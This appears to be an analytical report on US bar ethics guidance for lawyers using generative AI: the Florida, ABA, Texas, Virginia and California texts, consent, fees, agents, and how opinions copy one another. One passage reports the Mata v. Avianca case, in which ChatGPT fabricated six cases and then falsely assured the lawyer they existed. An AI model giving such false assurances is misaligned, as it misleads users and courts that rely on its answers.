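# How Nonbinding AI Guidance From a Few States Becomes a National Standard

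## Who issues professional guidance in the United States, and what nonbinding means

Most of the advice that lawyers, doctors and insurers in the United States receive about artificial intelligence (AI) is nonbinding, which means that no one can be punished merely for ignoring it. Such advice is usually called soft law, meaning guidance that an official or professional body issues but that creates no legally enforceable duty of its own. A binding rule is a statute, regulation, court rule or rule of professional conduct that an authority can directly punish someone for breaking. Since late 2023, official and professional bodies have issued a good deal of soft law on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. A few state bars and national associations wrote first, and others cited, adapted or copied their text.

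### The states hold the power

The states, not the federal government, license lawyers, doctors and insurance companies, with small exceptions such as the separate federal bar for patent lawyers.

Each state's highest court adopts the rules of professional conduct for lawyers, and a disciplinary office investigates complaints and brings charges. Most state bars also have an ethics committee, made up largely of practicing lawyers, which answers questions about the rules. These committees have narrow authority. For example, the committee that issued the Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024), on generative AI, may not rule on questions of law, and it limited its answer to the hypothetical facts before it. In North Carolina, a written question that discloses a possible violation may be referred to the committee that handles grievances, according to the State Bar's *How the State Bar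 Rules on Questions of Legal Ethics*. In Arizona, a committee of the state supreme court, rather than the bar, now issues the formal opinions.

Each state legislature has passed a medical practice act and created a medical board to license and discipline physicians. The board can write binding regulations under that act and publish nonbinding policies or position statements. Insurance works in much the same way. The legislature enacts an insurance code, and a commissioner (elected in some states, appointed in most) licenses companies, reviews rates and examines how insurers treat customers. The commissioner needs a statute or a formal regulation to bind insurers to new requirements, but can send the industry a bulletin to explain how the department reads the existing code.

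### National bodies that write models

National bodies draft rules for state legislatures and courts, which would otherwise start from scratch and produce fifty different sets. These drafts are usually model documents, which have no force until a state adopts them.

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a private membership association. Its House of Delegates adopted the Model Rules of Professional Conduct in August 1983, and state courts then adopted them one at a time, often with changes. In *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*, for example, the Arkansas Supreme Court made local additions to the ABA text, including wording that lets a lawyer advertise as a "Board Recognized Specialist" under the state's own plan. The ABA's ethics committee interprets the Model Rules in formal opinions, including Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (July 2024). These opinions are advisory, and the Model Rules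 they interpret are not themselves binding unless a state adopts them.

The members of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) are the state boards. Their delegates vote on policies, including one on AI in April 2024. According to the FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, these policies are meant to guide state boards and encourage consistency among them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is likewise made up of state regulators. It drafts model laws for legislatures and model bulletins for commissioners, and it adopted a bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Bulletins are much faster than model laws because a commissioner can issue one without waiting for the legislature.

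The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) differs from the other issuers. It is a federal agency within the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards for industry at large. It has no power to regulate the companies that use them, and its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Legislatures can still refer to the framework in statutes, and some have.

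### One lawyer, one chatbot and six kinds of text

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's whole file, including medical records and a settlement figure, into a free chatbot to get a summary. The chatbot company's terms allow it to train on what users type, and the lawyer has not asked the client. Six kinds of text might be relevant. From weakest to strongest, they are a task force report, an advisory ethics opinion, a board policy, a comment to a rule, a rule, and a statute.

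The ABA created a Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in 2023 and published the group's first report in August 2024, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. No one can enforce such a report. An opponent could do little more than quote it to show what well-informed lawyers knew about chatbots by then.

An **advisory ethics opinion** is a bar committee's published view of how existing conduct rules apply to a question. In Mississippi's Opinion 267, which closely fits the example, the committee advised lawyers to read an AI tool's terms of use, leave out identifiable client information if possible, and get the client's informed consent if a risk remained. The lawyer in the example did none of this, but a disciplinary office cannot charge the lawyer with violating the opinion itself.

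The Minnesota Supreme Court explained the reasons most fully in *In Re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42* (2001). A client had dismissed his lawyer while owing the firm about $9,000 in fees, and the firm withheld a deposition transcript until he reimbursed its cost of about $445. The state's discipline director admonished the lawyer. The only real ground was Opinion 13 of the Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, under which a lawyer may not withhold client files to collect copying costs or fees. The court reversed. It reasoned that only the court can adopt rules and that it generally does so after public comment and hearings, while the board issued opinions on whatever it thought important, often without consulting the public. Letting the board punish breaches of its own opinions would therefore give it the court's power. The court concluded that opinions interpreting existing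 rules deserve "careful consideration", but that discipline requires clear and convincing evidence that a lawyer broke a rule. In a footnote, it added that two discipline directors, writing in 1983 and 1989, had read essentially the same language in opposite ways on whether clients were entitled to transcripts they had not paid for.

The decision protects lawyers less than it may seem to. The director lost after relying on the opinion and leaving out Rule 1.16(d), the rule on returning client property that the opinion interpreted. A director could avoid that mistake by charging the chatbot lawyer under the confidentiality rule and citing an ethics opinion only to explain what that rule means.

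Most other states also treat these opinions as advice. Under a Texas statute, committee opinions do not bind the state supreme court, and the Washington State Bar Association (2025) calls its own "advisory only". The State Bar of California also describes its opinions as nonbinding, but notes that the state's courts often cite them. Tennessee is an exception. Under the procedures in *Section 5 Ethics Opinions*, a formal opinion binds both the disciplinary board and the person who asked for it, so a Tennessee lawyer who asked in advance could hold the board to its answer.

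A **board policy** is a position that a governing or licensing board adopts by vote. Medical boards issue many of them. For lawyers, the nearest equivalent is California's *Practical Guidance* on generative AI. The State Bar's trustees replaced the November 2023 original with a new version in May 2026. The new version warns that a tool may learn from what a lawyer types and use it in a response to someone else, which is the risk in the example. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) describes the document to the trustees as a resource for lawyers while further rules are under consideration.

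A policy carries more weight than a committee's opinion when the body that adopts the policy also runs the investigations, because it amounts to a warning of how the investigators will read the law. Any charge must still rest on a statute, a regulation or a rule. The line between policies and opinions is not sharp. Minnesota's opinions came from a board with disciplinary powers, but the court still treated them as advice.

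Most states print official comments beneath each rule of professional conduct to explain it. Under the North Dakota Courts' version, which is typical, comments guide interpretation but the text of the rule is authoritative. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (1989) distinguishes rules, which use "shall", from comments, which often use "may" or "should" and leave lawyers discretion they cannot be disciplined for exercising. However, Spahn (2022), in *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*, points out that some ABA comments use "should" where "must" would be better. Minnesota's supreme court has never adopted the comments, yet they generally match the enforcement position of the Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility, which advises lawyers to read, consider and follow them.

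In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 guidance into the comments to the professional conduct rules. One result is a proposed new comment to rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the comment, a lawyer would "reveal" a confidence by exposing it to an AI tool if doing so creates a substantial risk of use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. Whether the tool keeps the data or trains on it would count in judging the risk. The comment would make it very hard for the chatbot lawyer to argue that typing into software reveals nothing to anybody, which is the lawyer's best defense. The proposal is not yet in force. It has already been through two rounds of public comment, and the State Bar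 of California's *Public Comment* page lists it as open again until January 12, 2027.

Unlike nonbinding guidance, a rule of professional conduct can be enforced directly against a lawyer. Mississippi's Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to the representation of a client without informed consent. It does not mention AI, but it still applies when a lawyer uses it. The disciplinary office would have to prove that the lawyer revealed the information, and the penalties available in most states run from a private admonition to disbarment. The client might also sue. The rules were not designed as a basis for civil liability, but according to the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a violation may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the applicable standard of conduct.

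California's SB 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, adds a section to the code that governs the state's lawyers. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars a lawyer from entering confidential information into a generative AI system unless access to it is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorized, who must themselves have a duty to protect it. An earlier draft covered only "public" AI systems. The section makes no exception for client consent, the remedy that Mississippi's committee recommended. Like most California statutes signed in 2026, it should take effect on January 1, 2027. A lawyer who pasted the file after that date would face a charge of breaking the statute itself, and the meaning of "reveal" would not be at issue.

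SB 574 also amends the Code of Civil Procedure so that a court could sanction the same lawyer for filing a brief with citations that no responsible attorney had personally verified. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the measure largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* grants that the criticism has some force, but argues that ethics opinions and court orders lack a statute's uniformity and enforceability. The chatbot example supports the law firm, at least on uniformity, because before the statute the answer depended on how a disciplinary office read one verb.

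### When guidance works as a national standard

A text low on this ladder can still govern what people do across the country. In this report, a de facto national standard is guidance that meets three conditions: states or professional bodies have widely adopted or copied it, people follow it even where no one has adopted it, and ignoring it has serious consequences.

Each condition needs its own evidence, and copying is the easiest to see. Mississippi's committee wrote "We adopt the ABA Ethics Committee's analysis" on how much checking an AI tool's work requires, and reproduced the passage. Minnesota is a small example of how guidance can spread without being adopted. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board Opinions* page lists eleven active opinions, none on AI. But in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*, the state's discipline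 director, Humiston (2024), recommended the ABA's Opinion 512 to any lawyer with even a minor interest in the subject and praised the guidance from Florida and California. This recommendation does not prove that lawyers comply.

The hardest condition to establish is that disregarding the guidance has consequences. If Minnesota's court is right, a professional cannot be disciplined just for disregarding it. Any consequences have to come indirectly, through a disciplinary office that interprets a rule in light of an opinion, a jury deciding what a careful professional would have done, or an insurer setting terms of coverage.

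The first of three questions that run through the chapters ahead is whether the guidance converges, so that a lawyer in Mississippi and one in California are told the same thing. Similar answers would not prove that anyone copied, because most states start from the same ABA rules and their committees could agree simply because they were reading the same words. The Maine Task Force on Ethics gave conformity with other states as an advantage of adopting those rules.

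Early mistakes can last, even though an opinion is easy to withdraw. Minnesota's board has repealed 15 of its 26 opinions, but a repeal in one state does not change the copies in others. Opinion 13 is still on the active list, although the court openly doubted its reading of the rule in 2001.

California's experience can be read either way on whether guidance delays binding rules. The committee that drafted the state's guidance thought that guidance and comments would be enough until AI raised problems the existing rules could not handle, and that approach might delay binding rules. But the legislature passed SB 574 less than three years after the first guidance appeared, and Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* described the bill as a codification of that guidance.

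## What the AI opinions for lawyers say, and where they disagree

The committees that have advised lawyers about generative AI agree on almost all the principles. They apply the existing conduct rules, hold lawyers responsible for work that AI drafted, and do not let lawyers bill for hours not worked. They disagree more about what lawyers must do in practice, most of all about when a lawyer needs a client's consent to enter the client's information into an AI tool and whether a flat fee must fall when the tool saves time.

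### The first wave, from California to the ABA

California was the first state with AI guidance for lawyers. According to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*, its Practical Guidance appeared on November 16, 2023. *Selected State Bar Guidance and Opinions*, a collection of early texts, reprints that version. The guidance is five pages long and mostly a two-column table, with rule numbers on the left and advice on the right. The drafters asked lawyers to read it as guiding principles and not as "best practices", but many entries use "must". A paper from the Arizona Judicial Branch gives the guidance less weight than a formal ethics opinion, but notes that someone could still cite it in a disciplinary case.

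Florida was working on an opinion at the same time. The North Carolina State Bar's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in a Law Practice* (2024) dates the Florida proposal to November 13, 2023, three days before California's guidance. The Florida Bar's Board of Governors had directed its ethics review committee to write it. In the official notice, *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers' use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the committee invited comments from bar members, postmarked by January 2, 2024, which gave them about seven weeks, over the holidays. The board scheduled its discussion for January 19, and the final opinion has the same date.

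Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* reprints the final opinion, along with the ABA and Texas opinions. The final opinion differs from the proposal in only a few places, two of them important. The proposal required a lawyer to "always" review an AI tool's work, while the final opinion requires review in situations where a paralegal's work would need it. The other change made the opinion stricter. The proposal advised lawyers to tell prospective clients that they were communicating with an AI program, and the final opinion requires it.

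No Florida rule mentioned generative AI, so the committee reasoned by analogy from the bar's older opinions, mainly comparing AI to paralegals. It acknowledged that Florida's supervision rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person", but applied the standards to AI anyway. It concluded that firms need policies on AI, that lawyers are responsible for what the tool produces, and that lawyers may not delegate to it anything that requires a lawyer's own judgment, such as negotiating a claim. Its advice on website chatbots came from an older opinion on paralegals who interview prospective clients. It took the idea that the need for client consent should grow with the risk from an opinion on overseas paralegals.

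On confidentiality, the committee considered the Florida Bar's 2013 advice about cloud storage "equally applicable" to AI. That advice, which drew on opinions from New York and Iowa, told lawyers to make sure a storage company has an enforceable duty to keep files confidential and to report a breach or a subpoena. It also told them to look into the company's reputation and security, and to find out whether it keeps the files after the service ends or claims any rights in them.

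The committee worried most that an AI tool might reveal one user's information in its answers to someone else. The cloud comparison leaves out this risk, because a storage company has no reason to show one customer's files to another. The committee therefore also asked whether the program is "self-learning", meaning that it adds what users type to what it draws on later. The cloud opinions had not needed this question. Other committees soon used the term "self-learning" too.

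The next guidance came from New Jersey on January 24, 2024, and the District of Columbia on April 11 (Babler, *2024 Developments in the Ethical Rules Governing the Use of AI*, 2024). New Jersey's courts issued a notice that confirmed the existing rules cover AI, stressed the duty to verify citations and prohibited false evidence, according to *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), Internet For Lawyers' running list of such documents.

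The D.C. Bar's *Attorneys' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters* is built around *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. According to the opinion, a lawyer turned to ChatGPT because his usual research database covered few federal decisions and he believed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". It produced six cases that did not exist. When opposing counsel and the court could not find them, he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that Westlaw had them. The court ordered the lawyers to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. The D.C. committee thought the lawyer who used ChatGPT would have acted differently had he understood that it predicts likely words and does not look up cases. The case also shows a limit of Florida's comparison of AI to paralegals, since a lawyer who doubts a paralegal's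 citation can usually learn something useful by asking the paralegal.

The Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association's *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed on May 22, according to Tort Talk's *Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association Issue a Joint Formal Opinion* (2024). Ambrogi (2024), in *New Legal Ethics Opinion Cautions Lawyers*, called it a politer way of telling lawyers not to be stupid, but it also addressed conflicts of interest. The two committees worried that a model could use information from one client's matter in another's, in breach of the rules that protect current and former clients.

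The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. Its committee called AI a rapidly moving target and expected that it and the state committees would have to update their advice. The opinion is more specific than the earlier texts about when a lawyer must get consent or tell a client about AI, and about how to charge for it.

### The opinions since July 2024

The New York City Bar issued its opinion in August 2024. It used California's table format and much of its wording but changed some of the verbs. For example, it says a lawyer "must" supplement AI research with human research, where California says "may". North Carolina adopted its opinion on November 1, and Mississippi issued one the same month. Texas issued Opinion 705 in February 2025 at the request of a state bar task force, and the committee called it a "snapshot" of concerns at that moment.

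The Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) followed in April. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which deals only with fees, took effect in November. The newest general texts are the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which is largely a set of checklists, and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the 2023 version in May.

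The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) describes a clear national trend in these texts toward permitting AI and requiring lawyers to use it competently. That description is accurate but incomplete. The table compares the instructions to lawyers in eight of the texts.

| Text | Checking the output | Client consent | Telling clients about AI | Flat fees when AI saves time |
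|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | Review and correct all of it | No mention; anonymize, and use only secure tools | Should consider it | No advice |
| Florida 24-1, 2024 | Verify all research; review other work as for a paralegal | Recommended if a third-party tool would receive confidences | Must identify chatbots and explain AI charges | Suggested as a way to share the savings |
| ABA 512, 2024 | Depends on the tool and the task | Required for "self-learning" tools | Must if the client asks, or if AI affects the fee or a significant decision | The same fee may be unreasonable |
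| North Carolina 2024-1 | Review and evaluate all of it | Required to delegate substantive tasks | Generally unnecessary for ordinary tasks | Allowed if not clearly excessive and the client consents |
| Texas 705, 2025 | Always verify | Needed unless the lawyer is reasonably satisfied that the tool is safe | Should consider explaining the risks to confidential information | No advice |
| Alaska 2025-1 | Verify all research; other review depends on the tool and task | Needed to enter confidences in an unprotected tool | Depends on what the client would expect | Fees must be proportionate to work and time |
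| Alabama 2026-01 | Verify every citation and factual assertion | Required when risks "cannot be eliminated" | Should consider it | No specific advice |
| California, 2026 | Review all of it | Required if the tool may present material risks | Must consider it | Allowed; lawyers may build the savings into their rates |

### Competence and checking the output

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, and may rely on someone else's expertise to get it. No committee expects lawyers to become technical experts. Alabama also treats choosing a product as a matter of competence, so a lawyer may break the competence rule just by adopting a tool without checking its accuracy or data policies.

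The committees have also asked whether competence might one day require lawyers to use AI. The Texas committee thought its rule "almost certainly" does not require it now, but it warned lawyers against retreating unnecessarily from technology that saves clients money. The ABA committee thought such a duty was conceivable. The Alaska committee noted that a lawyer probably cannot be competent today without email and word processing, and it told lawyers to keep asking whether AI has become reasonably necessary.

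The opinions all agree that a lawyer must check a brief's citations and analysis before filing it, and some courts add their own disclosure rules. The opinions disagree about work that is never submitted to a court.

Suppose a lawyer has several hundred leases to summarize. Under Opinion 512, the lawyer may test an AI tool on a smaller batch, compare its summaries with the documents, and rely on it for the rest if the summaries are accurate. The ABA committee added that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, which has since drawn criticism. The Texas committee told lawyers always to verify "any responses", which, read literally, rules out sampling. Alabama's best practices call for lawyers to check AI summaries of facts against the source documents and record the tool, date, task, output and checking. Rereading every lease would cancel most of the savings, so these differences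 in wording could determine whether the tool is worth using.

Florida's change of wording also matters here. Its final opinion still requires a lawyer to verify all of a tool's research, but a lawyer who would not reread everything a trusted paralegal summarized can argue that AI summaries don't need rereading either. The comparison assumes that lawyers can come to trust a tool as they would a paralegal, after it has done similar work well for a long time, but vendors can change their models without much notice. California's 2026 guidance addresses that problem by requiring lawyers to reassess a system periodically and whenever they give it a new kind of task.

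### When the client must consent

The lawyer in the previous chapter who pasted a client's file into a free chatbot would be in trouble almost anywhere. A more careful lawyer is a better test of where the opinions disagree. Suppose this lawyer pays for a tool whose contract forbids training on client data, and uses it to draft a brief from the same medical records without asking the client.

This is probably fine in Texas. The Texas rule lets a lawyer share confidential information with outside service providers when reasonably necessary for the representation, and the committee had already applied it to a copying service in 2006 and to cloud storage in 2018. If the lawyer is reasonably confident that the provider will protect the information, client consent is not strictly necessary, although the committee told lawyers to consider explaining the risks. Alaska's test would give much the same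 result, as would California's current one if the tool presents no material risk.

North Carolina's committee looks at the task as well as the data, so the contract alone does not settle the matter. A lawyer need not tell a client about using AI for ordinary work such as legal research. But a lawyer who delegates "substantive tasks" to AI is in effect outsourcing legal work, and an earlier North Carolina opinion requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer does that. Drafting a brief would seem to qualify as a substantive task. West Virginia appears to be stricter still. According to Internet For Lawyers, the state's 2024 opinion advises lawyers to consult clients before using AI tools in a representation and to get their consent in writing.

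Florida's committee recommended but did not require consent whenever a third-party program would receive confidential information, because the state's rule already lets a lawyer disclose what is reasonably necessary to serve the client's interest.

The ABA's answer is less clear because its opinion states the consent rule in two ways. In its discussion of confidentiality, the committee required informed consent before a lawyer enters client information into a "self-learning" tool. For other tools, it told lawyers to weigh the risks based on the client, matter, task and tool. That would probably let the careful lawyer go ahead. But when the committee referred back to this rule later, in its discussion of communication, it left out "self-learning". Read literally, that sentence requires consent for every tool that receives client information. The first version is the better reading because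 the second is presented only as a summary of it, but a cautious firm could reasonably follow either.

The ABA also says that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough to get the client's consent. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is being used, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client gains. Few lawyers could explain this well when they know how a product works mainly from the vendor's terms of use. The opinion acknowledges that the risk is hard to evaluate.

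The Florida and ABA opinions conflict on whether lawyers need client consent to use AI software that runs inside their firm. Florida's does not require consent if the tool sends nothing to a third party. The ABA's requires it for a "self-learning" tool even if only the firm's own lawyers use it, because one client's facts could surface in work for another client or reach a lawyer whom the firm has screened from the case. North Carolina's committee also doubted that in-house tools are safer, noting that a firm's servers may be easier to attack than a large company's and that some customized programs still send what users type back to a central system.

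Much of the disagreement comes from which older opinion each committee used as its model. Committees that compared AI to cloud storage or a copying service asked whether the vendor is secure. North Carolina's committee compared substantive AI work to outsourcing and asked whether the client knew who was doing it. Both comparisons are defensible, and the rules don't specify which to use.

California has changed its advice on confidentiality. The 2023 guidance told lawyers to anonymize client information and to keep confidential information out of any tool without adequate protection. That advice did not mention consent. The 2026 version lets a lawyer use a riskier tool if the client gives informed consent. SB 574 should largely end that option in January 2027, about seven months after the new guidance appeared.

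The Texas committee described the ABA and Florida opinions as going "a step further" than California by suggesting consent before lawyers use AI tools. That slightly overstates both opinions, since neither calls for consent when no client information goes into the tool. A Texas lawyer who read only the Texas opinion would think the national advice is stricter than it is.

### Telling clients

A lawyer may have to tell a client about using AI even when the client's consent isn't required. In the clearest cases, according to the ABA's committee, a lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks, if the engagement agreement requires it, if it is relevant to the fee, or if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as when the lawyer relies on it to estimate how a lawsuit will end.

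The New York City committee limited its advice to AI that lawyers do not routinely use, and said that tools such as grammar checkers and legal search engines need no disclosure. It also suggested that lawyers consider discussing a client's request to use no AI before agreeing to it. Under Alaska's test, disclosure depends on what the client would expect. These approaches should give similar results today, but the duty to disclose will shrink as AI becomes routine and clients come to expect firms to draft with it.

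Alabama's committee noted that no state rule requires disclosure in all circumstances and left most disclosure decisions to the lawyer's judgment. California told lawyers in 2023 that they "should consider" disclosure and in 2026 that they "must consider" it. Even under the 2026 wording, a lawyer who briefly considers disclosure and decides against it has arguably complied.

### Fees

The opinions largely agree that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. In North Carolina's example, an estate planning lawyer charges $300 an hour and used to spend about three hours on a standard set of documents. With AI the work takes one hour, so the lawyer may bill only one hour. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information for a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Both follow the principle of a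 1993 ABA opinion.

The committees differ somewhat on charging clients for AI software. Florida's treats a monthly subscription as overhead when the lawyer cannot determine each matter's actual cost, and does not let the lawyer divide it among clients. North Carolina's allows a general administrative fee that includes AI if the client agrees. Alabama's and California's treat subscriptions as overhead in most cases. California's lets lawyers pass on charges for a particular matter, with no markup unless the client gives informed written consent. Lawyers generally may not charge for learning to use the tool, but the ABA's committee made an exception for a client who asks for a specific product that the lawyer does not know.

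The most money is at stake in flat fees. Suppose the North Carolina lawyer had always charged a flat $900 for the documents, based on three hours of work, and now finishes them in one hour with AI. Must the lawyer lower the fee?

The ABA's committee wrote that charging the same flat fee "may be unreasonable" if AI makes the work much quicker. It supported this with a Maryland case about a lawyer who charged $1,000 and did little or no work. The comparison is weak because the estate planning client still gets a complete and checked set of documents. Alaska's committee said more bluntly that fees must be proportionate to the work performed and the time expended, and it did not exempt flat fees. Taken literally, that rule would require the lawyer to lower the $900 fee. North Carolina's committee would let the lawyer charge a flat fee if the client consents and the fee is not clearly excessive,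 which is a looser test than reasonableness. Florida's committee even recommended flat fees as a way for lawyer and client to share the benefit.

Virginia's opinion is the most clearly favorable to lawyers. Under it, charging the same non-hourly fee whether or not the lawyer uses AI is "not per se unreasonable". The Virginia State Bar asked the state's supreme court to consider the opinion in July 2025, and the court approved it on November 24, effective immediately.

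The bar's argument starts from the rule on fees, which lists eight factors. Time and labor are only part of the first factor, which also covers the skill the work requires. AI reduces the time but may increase the skill required, because someone has to know how to instruct the tool and spot its errors. Other factors, such as the lawyer's experience and the results for the client, do not depend on time. The bar conceded that market prices might fall as lawyers become more efficient, but it did not think the rule should force lawyers to give up the gains while clients still receive value.

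Virginia's opinion departs from the ABA's Opinion 512 in emphasis and in the likely outcome of a close case, though not enough to make the same conduct plainly proper under one and plainly improper under the other. The Daily Record (2025), writing when only the bar had adopted Virginia's opinion, reported that the two conclusions differ. Strictly speaking they are compatible, because a fee that "may be unreasonable" under the ABA's opinion is not automatically so. They differ in how much the saved time counts. It is the only reason the ABA's committee gave for doubting the fee, while Virginia's opinion rejects treating time as the decisive factor and adds that "contrary views" undervalue the technology. Different rules cannot explain this disagreement, as they might for North Carolina, because Virginia's rule requires a reasonable fee and lists the same eight factors as the ABA's.

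Virginia's position relies on clients to bargain, which works best for a company that collects quotes from several firms and will notice if one has not lowered its price. Someone who buys one will in a lifetime cannot make that comparison. The opinion gives that client some protection, since a lawyer must adequately explain the fee and may have to say more when AI has substantially cut the hours.

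### Supervision and AI agents

A firm's duty to supervise its staff extends to their use of AI. Under Opinion 512, managers must establish clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure people are trained. Under California's guidance, managers "should" have such policies. Alaska's committee deliberately left the content of any policy to each firm.

The committees agree less on what lawyers are supervising. Alabama's committee treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, while North Carolina's places it somewhere between office software and support staff. Oregon's latest opinion, No. 2026-208, concerns AI agents that handle the first contact with prospective clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the lawyer must supervise the company that provides the service, and the agent does not count as an assistant. Oregon's approach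 leads lawyers to focus on contracts and vendor oversight, while the assistant model leads them to focus on reviewing the work, though a careful lawyer would do both.

Agents make the question more pressing because they carry out a series of steps on their own, and a mistake may reach a court or an opponent before anyone reads it. The Alabama guidance gives the example of an agent that notices a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client and enters the deadline in the calendar. Alabama's best practices call for a documented human check before an agent acts, written limits on what it may do alone, and regular audits of its logs. They also reprint ten proposed "commandments" for legal agents by a lawyer at Akerman, one of which forbids an agent to hallucinate. No one can yet guarantee that an agent won't, and the bar added that a lawyer's oversight will always be necessary.

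California's 2026 guidance is firmer, stating that lawyers must not let an agent file documents, communicate with a court, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. It bases the supervision of agents on the duty of competence, which avoids the question of whether software can be an assistant. ABA Opinion 512, which many states cite, covers generative AI but does not discuss agents, so the states have gone further than the ABA on this subject.

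### How many jurisdictions have issued something

At least 20 jurisdictions have an official or professional document on AI and legal ethics, though the total depends on what counts. Internet For Lawyers listed 17 of them as of July 25, 2026 (16 states and the District of Columbia), and its compilers do not claim that the list is complete. The other three are Alabama, Missouri (whose 2024 informal opinion the Alaska committee cited) and Georgia, which has published an AI toolkit, according to the National Law Review. There may be more, since no one keeps a complete register.

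Fourteen of the 20 have an advisory ethics opinion for lawyers from a statewide body, though Virginia's covers only fees. Among the other six, California, Georgia and Illinois have practical guides, and New Jersey has the notice from its courts. New York has a state bar task force report and two opinions from the New York City Bar, and Michigan has a 2023 opinion mainly for judges. Lawyers in a state without its own guidance are still bound by the conduct rules, and can look to Opinion 512 for an interpretation.

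## How one committee's text reaches the others

Ethics committees read one another's work and usually cite it, so some of the advice in the AI opinions predates the technology it covers. Florida's advice on choosing an AI vendor, for example, can be traced through New York to a New Jersey committee that was considering scanned documents in 2006.

### How the text travels

Most often, a committee cites another state's opinion and adopts its conclusion, sometimes with its wording. This can happen before the original is final. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Ethics*, a white paper by Marchant and Tiano on the Arizona courts' website, relied on Florida's opinion while it was still a proposal. It quoted the proposal's statement that a lawyer "must always review" AI work and urged the ABA and the states to write a duty to supervise AI into their rules. Florida's board dropped "always" in January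 2024, but the white paper still quotes the stricter draft.

Less often, a committee quotes another committee's analysis and explicitly adopts it, as Mississippi's did. A national body can also gather what the states have written and restate it for the whole country, and states then cite the restatement. Oregon's first AI opinion followed this path. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) describes the opinion as similar in scope and content to the ABA's Opinion 512. The article says the opinion broke no new ground but is useful as reassurance that the national advice applies equally in Oregon.

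Some texts share drafters, though committees rarely disclose who wrote what. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia committees wrote one opinion together. Members also explain their committee's work elsewhere. Muchman (2024), a member of the ABA's ethics committee, wrote an article on Opinion 512 for the magazine of the National Conference of Bar Examiners. The article grew out of a talk to bar admissions officials in May 2024, almost three months before the ABA published the opinion.

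Continuing education probably reaches the most lawyers, because most states require them to take courses and the teachers need handouts. Browning and Brescia assembled their packet of AI opinions for a federal military appeals court's conference. In New York, the University at Buffalo's law school keeps the Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) among its course materials. Cooper (2025) taught Mississippi's public defenders their state's opinion in *Ethical Use of Generative AI for Criminal Defense Lawyers*, with the ABA's opinion in parentheses beside it.

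Teaching materials can reach disciplinary staff too. The Illinois ARDC, the commission that registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, quotes the ABA's test for informed consent in its own AI guide, although Illinois has no statewide ethics opinion on AI. Teaching materials can also misstate the original. An article in the Mississippi Bar's magazine presents Opinion 267, which is about AI, as a statement about outside vendors and cloud platforms, and then argues that the "same logic applies to AI".

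### Where Florida's vendor checks came from

In the New Jersey Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics' *Electronic Storage And Access of Client Files* (2006), a lawyer asked whether he could scan his paper files and retrieve them from anywhere in the world. The committee had faced a similar question in 1983, when it let two firms share a computer as long as each kept its cases on separate floppy disks. By 2006 floppy disks were obsolete, and the committee was reluctant to tie the confidentiality rule to any technology that might also become obsolete.

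It instead required the lawyer to entrust files only to an outside company with "an enforceable obligation to preserve confidentiality and security", and to use "available technology to guard against reasonably foreseeable attempts to infiltrate the data". A lawyer who prudently judged that both conditions were met had taken reasonable care.

Four years later a solo practitioner in New York wanted to back up client files online. No New York committee had addressed online storage, so the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 842* (2010) looked to New Jersey and to two Arizona opinions. The New York committee kept both New Jersey conditions almost word for word and added others, including a check that the company would warn the lawyer if served with a demand for client files. But it made the list optional by writing that reasonable care "may include consideration of" these steps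 and joining them with "and/or". The committee's *Ethics Opinion 940* (2012) applied the same standard of reasonable care to backup tapes.

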